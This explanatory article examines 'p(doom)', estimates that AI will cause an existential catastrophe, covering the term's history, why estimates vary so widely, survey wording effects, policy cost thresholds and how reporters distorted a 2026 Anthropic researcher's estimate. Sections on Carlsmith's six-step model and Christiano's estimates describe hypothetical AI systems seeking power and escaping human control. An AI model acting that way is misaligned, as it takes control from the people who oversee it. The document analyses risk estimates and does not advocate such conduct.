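# How identities form around estimates of AI catastrophe risk

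## What a catastrophe estimate for AI is, and what a social identity is

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. Researchers, company heads and government officials have given estimates ranging from almost zero to almost one. Critics call a person with a high estimate a "doomer", often as an insult, while an "accelerationist" is someone who wants AI development to go faster. Researchers have studied how a forecast about a technology becomes a marker of who somebody is, and whether that should change how much anyone trusts the forecast. The literature on AI is small, and the literature on nuclear power, climate change and other disputed risks is much older.

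An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. Some outcomes that everybody survives therefore count, possibly including a world in which people live comfortably under AI systems they can never again overrule. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

People mean different things by "doom". The philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* (2026) defines P(doom) as the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Estimates also differ in their deadlines and conditions. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, such as catastrophe given that someone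 builds superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. People who doubt that it is coming will usually give a higher probability of catastrophe if it is built than of catastrophe overall.

### Putting a number on something that has never happened

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, whether or not frequency data exist. A probability can also be a frequency, as when a fair die shows a six about one time in six, but humanity has never gone extinct, so no such frequency exists for human extinction. *What is "p(doom)"?*, on the explainer site AISafety.info, points out that one could instead count the extinctions of other species or past causes of mass death, but advises treating the resulting rates cautiously.

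Betting odds give such a number a meaning. The site's example is a match between two teams that have never met. A spectator who gives team A a 20% chance of winning should regard odds of 4 to 1 against it as fair, because a £1 bet on A would win £4 with probability 0.2 and lose £1 with probability 0.8, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. In general, the fair odds against an event of probability *p* are (1 − *p*) to *p*. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so in that case the odds only describe a belief, without the financial losses that push a bookmaker to correct bad odds.

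People usually defend giving a number by arguing that words are less clear. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she said she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant 0%, she said it was more like 15%. Another self-described optimist might mean less than 1%, and if both used only the word, neither would notice the disagreement.

Numbers can also inform decisions. Unlike the statement "AI is risky," they can give people a specific threshold to argue over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, once wrote in an online exchange that he thought the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity was easily above 10%. He said that if someone could show it was under 1%, he would drop AI and turn to more pressing dangers.

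Some of the people who give these estimates put little weight on them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. AISafety.info says that a person's figure may drift with whatever they are thinking about, without any new information. It seems fair to read a p(doom) as a rough report of a state of mind, in which the difference between 15% and 20% probably means very little but the difference between 1% and 50% means a good deal.

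One person can also sincerely give two different estimates. An independent impression reflects only their own reasoning, while an all-things-considered estimate also takes into account what other people think. In June 2024, Hinton gave an estimate above 50% based on his own reasoning, and 10% to 20% after allowing for the views of others.

### From a forum comment to the news

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" dates from May 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, a community interested in sound reasoning and, from early on, in the dangers of AI. The commenter, a sceptical programmer named Tim Tyler, wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated". By doom he meant the end of the world in general, and his examples included the Doomsday Clock. He explained the high estimates by people's motives, suspecting that those who announced great dangers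 often had plans to save the world, and that alarm drew attention. In 2010 he used the term again, warning readers against asking an organisation that raised money to prevent doom how likely doom was.

The term's known history then has a gap of about a decade. In late 2021 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah told Yudkowsky that one point was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", in a chat log MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger question. Shah did not explain "p(doom)" and Yudkowsky did not ask, which suggests that people working on AI safety already used it in conversation. Nobody seems to have found written evidence connecting this use to Tyler's.

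The wider press took up p(doom) in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton began to warn publicly about AI. That December, *The New York Times* described it as a grim new metric in Silicon Valley. A day later, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained the term as a score out of 100 and added that a high one "means you're a doomer". Its writer gave a personal figure of "maybe 0.05", which is one chance in 2,000 on a score out of 100 but one in 20 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

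P(doom) became headline news in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that an esoteric debate had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and the public.

### How far apart the estimates are

In April 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the probability below 0.01%, lower than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, declined to give a figure in September 2026, calling the chance of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing". He thought AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were worth debating, however.

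Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, which he repeated in August 2026, is in the range where many of the best-known estimates fall. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance in September 2025 that things go "really, really badly", and said of p(doom), "I really hate that term". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%, a figure that Scribner listed in September 2026.

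LeCun's answer is equivalent to odds of at least 9,999 to 1 against catastrophe, and Yampolskiy's to odds of 9,999 to 1 in favour of it. Differences of definition must account for some of the spread in estimates, since "really, really badly" covers more than extinction does, but they seem very unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two men.

However, famous people are a poor sample of the field. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would lead to human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, so at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. The mean was higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

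### Social identity and opinion-based groups

A social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. That group can be a nation, a profession, or an opinion-based group, whose members identify with one another because they share an opinion.

Suppose a town council proposes to close a street to cars. At first the residents only have opinions about it. Some expect the traffic to spill into the next street, and others expect most of it to disappear. Then the opponents start a campaign, with window posters and a group chat. A few months later, one member says "we" when she talks about the campaign, and she takes an insult to it personally. The other members may differ from her in age, income and party, but they share her view about the road, and for her that view has become part of who she is. A neighbour who agrees with every word on the poster but never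 feels like one of the campaigners has the opinion without the identity.

A private guess of 30% that AI will cause a catastrophe is only an opinion. It becomes the basis of an identity when the person feels some kinship with others who give similar estimates and sees people who say 1% as the other side. Being called a doomer by a stranger is not enough, because the person may never think of doomers as "we".

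### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about p(doom) often confuse three claims that each need separate evidence: that a person's estimate indicates which group they belong to, that the group caused the estimate, and that the estimate is wrong.

A person's p(doom) can be evidence that they belong to a group without proving it. At a hypothetical conference of 100 people, 20 belong to AI safety groups. Of those 20, 15 give a p(doom) above 10%, as do 20 of the other 80. A randomly chosen attendee has a 20% chance of belonging to a safety group. If that person gives a number above 10%, the chance rises to 15 in 35, or about 43%, so a listener who assumed they belonged would still be wrong more often than right. *What is "p(doom)"?* summarises an argument by Isaac King, a critic of the term, that professing a high p(doom) in practice marks the speaker as part of a particular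 social group.

That arithmetic doesn't show how people arrived at their numbers. If the group caused a person's number, the same person would have given a different one among different friends. The pattern at the imaginary conference is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with people becoming worried first and joining afterwards, or with something else, such as shared technical training, producing both the worry and the membership. Similarly, the woman with the poster may expect traffic to spill over because the campaign told her so, or she may have joined the campaign because she had stood on the corner and counted cars.

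A traffic count after the closure would go a long way towards showing whether her forecast was wrong. P(doom) is harder to check, because a single event that either happens or does not cannot refute an estimate of 20%. Calling such an estimate wrong has to mean that it does not fit the available evidence and arguments. Knowing which group a person belongs to, or even that the group produced the number, is not enough to show this. A child may believe that the Earth is round only because everyone at school says so, and the belief is still true. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for concluding that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it.

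In his newsletter, Lambert makes one claim about what shapes AI researchers' beliefs and another about whether those beliefs are right. The first is that life inside the leading AI companies "will inevitably distort any human's understanding of technical progress", which he bases largely on his own and his friends' impressions of people who work there. The second is that AI systems that help to build their successors will run into human bottlenecks and their own weaknesses in intuition and creativity, so progress will not run away as the worried researchers expect. The second claim, unlike the first, bears on whether catastrophe is likely, regardless of how those researchers formed their views.

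Tyler's 2009 comments also addressed both the probability of doom and the people estimating it. On the probability, he argued that people had predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and had always been wrong. Another commenter objected that the world's survival so far is not evidence, presumably because nobody would be around to notice if it had ended. Tyler's remarks about heroism and attention were about the motives of the people making the estimates.

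Social and financial pressures can shape low estimates too. An engineer whose colleagues laugh at talk of extinction, and whose salary depends on the technology, may put the risk at 0.1% for reasons that have little to do with evidence, though the figure could still be right.

A social cause does affect how much weight testimony deserves. If fifty people arrive at 30% separately, their agreement is evidence for that estimate, but if forty-nine of them copied the fiftieth, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that one person's opinion. Learning about the copying removes a reason to believe the number without giving a reason to believe the opposite. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applies similar reasoning to public alarm, using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's concept of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because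 people keep encountering it. Such a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. When the researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with what Lichtenberg calls a nearly identical post, it drew 6.1 million views, a small fraction of the 2026 figure. The difference in audience is no evidence that the later warning was better founded.

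## How an estimate is built and what a single number leaves out

Some people reach a p(doom) by considering the whole question at once and reporting the number that feels right. Others split the question into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith produced the best-known step-by-step estimate while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results.

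### Carlsmith's six steps

The estimate concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand, reasonably accurately, what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps being true.

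| Step (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
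| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets might be much easier to build. Developers would also have reasons, such as lawsuits and regulation, to avoid releasing anything they could not trust. A disaster causing $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of humanity losing power altogether, and it might provoke governments into acting.

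Ten percentage points is a small disagreement about any of these questions. But raising every figure by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, increases the product to about 13%, and lowering every figure by ten points reduces it to 1.6%. Two people who made these opposite adjustments would never be more than 20 points apart on any step, but their totals would differ by a factor of nearly eight.

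When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note has no new figures for the steps, so a reader cannot tell which steps he had revised.

### Whether multiplying many steps biases the answer

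Yudkowsky has called this way of estimating the "multiple stage fallacy". One worry is that people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the final estimate. Suppose someone never goes above 80% for any step. If they break catastrophe into three steps, they will put it at 51% at most, and with six steps, at 26% at most. If they instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, they will put survival at 26% at most, and so catastrophe at 74% or more. The same caution can therefore produce a low or a high estimate of catastrophe, depending on which outcome they break into steps.

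People may also estimate a later step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith's figure of 40% for humanity losing power applies to a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage despite efforts to prevent it. Somebody who pictures today's world instead might say 10%, which would reduce the overall estimate to 1.3%.

A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls the product of his six probabilities a lower bound for catastrophes of this type and says he would probably add a percentage point or two.

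*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a related objection. The reviewer argues that the six steps encourage readers to ask whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask whether it will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Getting through one dangerous period does not make the next one safe, so the reviewer thought the framing could lead readers to underestimate the risk.

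Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps can also mislead, because it hides how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do need many conditions, and a possible bias in one method does not make the alternatives better. He also rebuilt the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. But this is weak evidence against the bias, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions and admits that he was by then used to thinking in six steps. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people the long or short version and compare their final estimates.

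He also mentions a social influence that could push his number up. He talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, who are "heavily selected for being concerned" about it. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities but said it was difficult.

### The event, the deadline and the conditions

Readers learn little from even a careful total by itself. Carlsmith's 5% covers catastrophes in which misaligned AI systems seek power, but not those in which AI helps a human group seize it. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that defining the category narrowly lowers the estimate and might give readers a false sense of security.

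An estimate also depends on how severe an outcome it covers. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic, rather than existential, when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about human extinction and about the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, from any cause, by 2100. According to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director, experts gave 6% for extinction and 20% for mass death. Superforecasters, generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, gave 1% and 9%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for mass death.

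The period an estimate covers can change the number just as much. If the risk of catastrophe were a constant 1% a year, the chance of one would be about 10% over ten years, 39% over fifty and 63% over a hundred, so three people who agree completely about the risk could give three different estimates.

Carlsmith's table also shows how leaving out conditions can misrepresent an estimate. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. That rises to 8% if the systems become possible and affordable, and to 10% if there are also strong incentives to build them. It rises to 25% if, in addition, safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and to 38% if the dangerous ones then do $1 trillion of damage. Quoting the 38% without its conditions would make him sound far more pessimistic than he was.

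### How expectations about policy change the total

What governments and companies do about AI is another condition, and speakers often leave it unstated. A p(doom) can be written as a sum over possible policies:

P(doom) = Σ P(policy) × P(doom | policy)

The overall chance of catastrophe is the chance of each policy the world might adopt times the chance of catastrophe if the world adopts it, added up across all the policies. The policies must not overlap and must cover every possibility.

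The following numbers are invented. Ana and Ben agree exactly on how dangerous AI would be under each of three policies, but Ana expects a race between companies and Ben thinks governments will probably step in.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe under it (both agree) | Ana's chance of the policy | Ben's chance of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race without binding rules | 40% | 70% | 10% |
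| Governments enforce safety rules | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Countries halt development until it is safe | 2% | 5% | 50% |

Ana's total is 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 32%. Ben's is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.02, or 11%. They disagree about politics, but somebody who heard only the totals might take Ana for a doomer and Ben for a moderate, and start explaining to Ben how AI systems could escape control, which he already believes.

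Equal totals can be just as misleading. Suppose a third person, Carla, is certain that companies will race but thinks a race has only an 11% chance of ending in catastrophe. She and Ben give the same p(doom), but she thinks the technology is much safer than he does and has far less faith in governments.

Real estimates have the same structure. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a figure of about 80%, and says that the other 20% comes mostly from the possibility that the US government will stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. A new treaty could therefore lower the 80% considerably without changing the author's view of the technology. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the danger, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, but they also write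 that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent it. Treating their expectation as a p(doom) of nearly 100% leaves out the chance of such a response.

### One researcher's several numbers

Paul Christiano has given an unusually full set of estimates. He formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he now heads the Alignment Research Center. In a 2023 post on LessWrong, he answered several versions of the question about a really bad outcome from AI:

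- He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%.
- He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.
- He gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years.

These outcomes overlap, so adding the three figures together would count some outcomes more than once. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks each figure into parts. The 22% consists of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by systems that those systems build. The 20% consists of 11% for most people dying because of a takeover and 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war. Christiano reached 46% by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for most people dying without one, and 15% for other permanent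 mistakes, such as creating a lasting dystopia.

His p(doom) depends on what "doom" means. If it means existential catastrophe, the best answer is 46%. If it means that AI takes over and most people die, the answer is 11%. The two figures are consistent because they are estimates of different outcomes. He also asked readers to treat all his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

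In replies under the post, Christiano said his 15% estimate for a takeover by systems that humans build would rise to about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid one. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, since a company that wants its product to work will make some effort anyway. Still, on his estimates, efforts to prevent a takeover remove more than two-thirds of the risk.

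News outlets reported a simpler version. Around the same time, Christiano told the Bankless podcast that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans died. Fortune (2023) quoted another remark from the interview, that the chance of doom might be up to 50-50 "shortly after you have A.I. systems that are human-level". Business Insider's headline, *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023), gave only the larger number, although the article quoted the smaller one. The Independent's headline, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, also gave only the larger number, and it left out the condition that human-level AI must come first.

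By November 2026 Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was giving estimates with much shorter deadlines. Opening a series of public lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower, because governments might slow things down. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quoted his sentence about the three years but not the coin flip or the assumption about the pace of development.

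A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. Constantin's (2026) article, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, included that condition, but its headline gave only the 10%.

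The coin flip and the 10% are compatible, since the coin flip covers three years at full speed and the 10% covers one year with some chance of slowing down. Neither can be compared directly with the 22% from 2023, which had no calendar deadline. But a coin flip within three years, even at full speed, is a much more urgent warning than anything in the 2023 list. He told Patel that the risk had changed from hypothetical to severe and near-term.

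### How the question changes the answer

Surveys make the effect of wording easier to measure because researchers can randomly assign people different versions of a question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) did this in the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

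That is the wrong way round, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey, again with medians of 5% and 10%, which makes an accident of sampling less likely. Perhaps the mention of control gave respondents a specific story to imagine, which made the outcome feel more probable.

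The version of the question described in the previous section added the words "within the next 100 years". This left the median unchanged and lowered the mean only slightly, from 16.2% to 14.4%. Either most respondents expected any such catastrophe to happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

The form of the answer may also affect the estimate. The survey told all respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then asked them to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%, well below the 16.2% when the survey asked directly about extinction or loss of power. Assuming that such machines will exist should, if anything, raise the figure. Asking people to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes may have lowered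 it, though the questions also differ in other ways.

Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when those machines would arrive. The 50% point was 17 years away among respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. The medians for extinction look fairly stable by comparison, with all of them between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* described those results as still to come.

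The Forecasting Research Institute found much bigger differences when it compared percentages with odds of the form "1 in X" in a survey of the public. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the institute asked. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. The estimates were much lower when respondents saw examples of the odds of other rare events.

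A person who thinks an event is very unlikely may write 1% on a percentage scale because it is the smallest whole number above zero. Odds make it easier to express a far smaller probability, and the examples show what very small probabilities look like. But the examples may also pull people's answers down towards them, so the lower answer is not necessarily more accurate. In the interview about the institute's work, Karger says that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the resulting numbers could be too high or too low.

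AI researchers may be less susceptible, since they work with numbers. Grace and colleagues also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, and take this as a sign that more examples would not make the researchers' estimates fall sharply. That seems reasonable, but only running the same experiment on AI researchers would settle it.

A well-worded question can still produce a misleading number if the report of the answers changes its meaning. In November 2025 the institute published early results from LEAP, a panel of AI experts it surveys repeatedly. It had asked them to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute restored the original wording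 after readers objected. The two are different because someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also sure that most of the panel will not.

### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A car insurer can use records of past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and a percentage can make their personal judgement look more rigorous than it is.

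This criticism also applies to Carlsmith's calculation. The multiplication is valid, but every number in it is a judgement, and he says readers should hold the results "very lightly". Splitting one guess into six helps readers see where they disagree with him, but it does not supply the missing data.

The usual reply is that governments cannot avoid making such judgements. AI Impacts argues that deciding to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on how large its harms and benefits will be. It also argues that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. Karger similarly says that people in AI policy debates assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say how big they think it is. He concedes that there is less evidence for the usefulness of subjective forecasts than for that of forecasts built on data, and that policymakers will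 find it hard to rely on an unexplained "black box number".

Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost £100 trillion, and that a £1 billion measure would cut its probability, *p*, by a tenth. The measure is worth its cost if *p* × 0.1 × £100 trillion > £1 billion, which is true for any *p* above 0.01%. A government that rejects the measure is acting as though the risk were below 1 in 10,000, or as though the measure would not work, even if no minister ever names a number. Estimates of 1% and 40% both favour going ahead, so this choice does not require a precise estimate.

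Now suppose that a long halt to AI development would cost £10 trillion and cut the probability by half. The halt is worth its cost only if *p* × 0.5 × £100 trillion > £10 trillion, so *p* must be above 20%. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% includes values above and below that threshold. A higher value for humanity's survival would lower the threshold, but choosing that value is another judgement. Refusing to give a number does not help the government either, because it still has to decide whether to halt.

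## How a number loses its conditions as it is repeated

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Hubinger agreed that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?*, he said in a follow-up post that Anthropic's current Claude models pose low risk. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

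This was a precise statement by the standards of p(doom). Hubinger specified the event (the death of every human being) and the deadline (September 2036), gave the number as a lower limit, and stated it as his own belief. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gave him credit for naming the event, because people who talk about existential risk often mean very different things by it. Only the word "could" was ambiguous, since a 10% chance that AI is able to kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will. Hubinger almost certainly meant "will". The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, kept his "could" and his number but left out the deadline.

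### How reporters and critics retold the post

Others repeated the estimate with an earlier deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later referred to a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The date probably came from Coxon, who had written that people building AI believe it could kill us all "by the end of the decade". That phrase resembles "within the next decade", but its deadline is about six years earlier. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both men but summarized their statements as a warning about "this decade". If the risk were the same every year, moving the deadline for a 10% risk from September 2036 to the end of 2030 would raise the annual risk from about 1% to about 2.4%.

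Headlines also mixed up the two men's claims. The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributed both to Coxon, although the article itself kept their claims separate. The headline *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributed Hubinger's deadline to Coxon and left out the number. Briefly's *Shut It Down* described Hubinger as a former Anthropic researcher, although he still worked there.

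Hubinger had written "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I" about the 10%. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a guest reporter recounted the number as something "we think". The presenter then spoke of "a roughly 10 percent chance" and seemed to attribute it to Coxon. The computer scientist Cal Newport went furthest with the headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which turned one employee's forecast into a threat by the company.

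Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed Hubinger's estimate in two ways. Hubinger wrote "over 10%", which is consistent with a private estimate of 11% or of 60%. Maxwell reported it as "10%", turning a lower limit into a best guess. Maxwell's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post. If the world had an even chance of adopting proper safeguards, and they would remove the danger completely, a 10% risk without safeguards would be a 5% risk overall. Maxwell reproduced the whole post further down, so a careful reader could catch both changes.

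The judgement that current models pose low risk was easy to leave out because it was in a separate post. Maxwell kept it, as did TechSpot (2026), Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* and the BBC report that readers discussed under Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The PBS News Hour discussion, Axios' article on the extinction debate and a critical blog post by the software engineer Jake Gold left it out, though the PBS presenter explained that the fear concerned a much more capable future system. Without such an explanation, people could easily think the danger was the chatbot already on their phones.

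The 2030 deadline made the warning more urgent, while "10%" and "without proper safeguards" made it milder. Scribner made it milder still by reporting a "non-zero chance", which could also describe a chance of one in a billion. Haste and the need to be brief seem likelier causes of these changes than a wish to frighten people, which cannot explain the milder wording.

### An audit of the best-known table

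Hubinger's number soon joined a table of 39 people's estimates in the online encyclopaedia that anyone can edit. In its late-2026 version, the table has one column for the figure and another for the date, and most of the conditions are in footnotes. Some of the rows are about quite different things:

| Person | Figure | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | >10% | Human extinction within ten years of September 2026 |
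| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | The outcome if someone creates superintelligence |
| Shane Legg | about 5–50% | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, as he saw it in 2011 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | The range outside which he thinks people are overconfident about AI takeover |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50% | Any scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role |
| The developer known as 15 | <1% | Human extinction from AI by 2100, allowing for people to intervene |
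| Sam Altman | >0% | A risk "big enough to take seriously" |

The date beside the name of Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is 23 May 2025, but that is the day an editor looked up the source, a LessWrong interview from May 2011. Anyone who uses the date column to track how opinion has changed would therefore place a view from DeepMind's early years in the era of ChatGPT. The range is also less of an estimate than it looks, because Legg answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

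Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, was discussing how AI might go if it became transformative very soon, in a world much like the present one. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who was highly confident about the outcome, by which he meant people who put the odds of a takeover under 10% or over 90%. He was describing the views he finds unreasonable in others, and someone whose own estimate was 20% or 80% could say the same thing.

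Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% on the condition that someone creates superintelligence. His estimate ranks far above Hubinger's in the table, but the two may not disagree. If Irving saw a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and no danger without it, his estimate for Hubinger's question would be at most 10%. Converting Hubinger's answer to a longer period is just as uncertain. It would rise to about 65% over a century if the risk were constant, but stay at 10% if all the danger fell in the first decade. The table gives no basis for choosing among these conversions.

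Other rows in the table have problems too. Yann LeCun's "<0.01%" comes from TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, where it appears with a comparison to an asteroid strike. According to Scribner, LeCun more recently called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which sets a much looser limit, since most people think nuclear war is far more likely than a deadly asteroid. Roman Yampolskiy's range of 99.9% to 99.999999% spans a factor of 100,000 in humanity's chance of avoiding doom, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million, even though it looks like the narrowest range in the table.

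Paul Christiano's row gives 50%, dated 3 May 2023, with his fuller estimates in a footnote. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) used a smaller figure from the same interview. The row does not include his later view. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Nine of the 39 rows have no date, so readers cannot tell how old those estimates are.

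Averaging the table would make the problem worse. An average needs one number per person, but the midpoint of Karnofsky's range is 50%, a figure he never gave, and Altman's ">0%" has no usable midpoint. Even if every entry were a single number, the average would combine answers to different questions from people whose quotes editors happened to find. It would also leave out people who refuse to give a number, such as Lambert.

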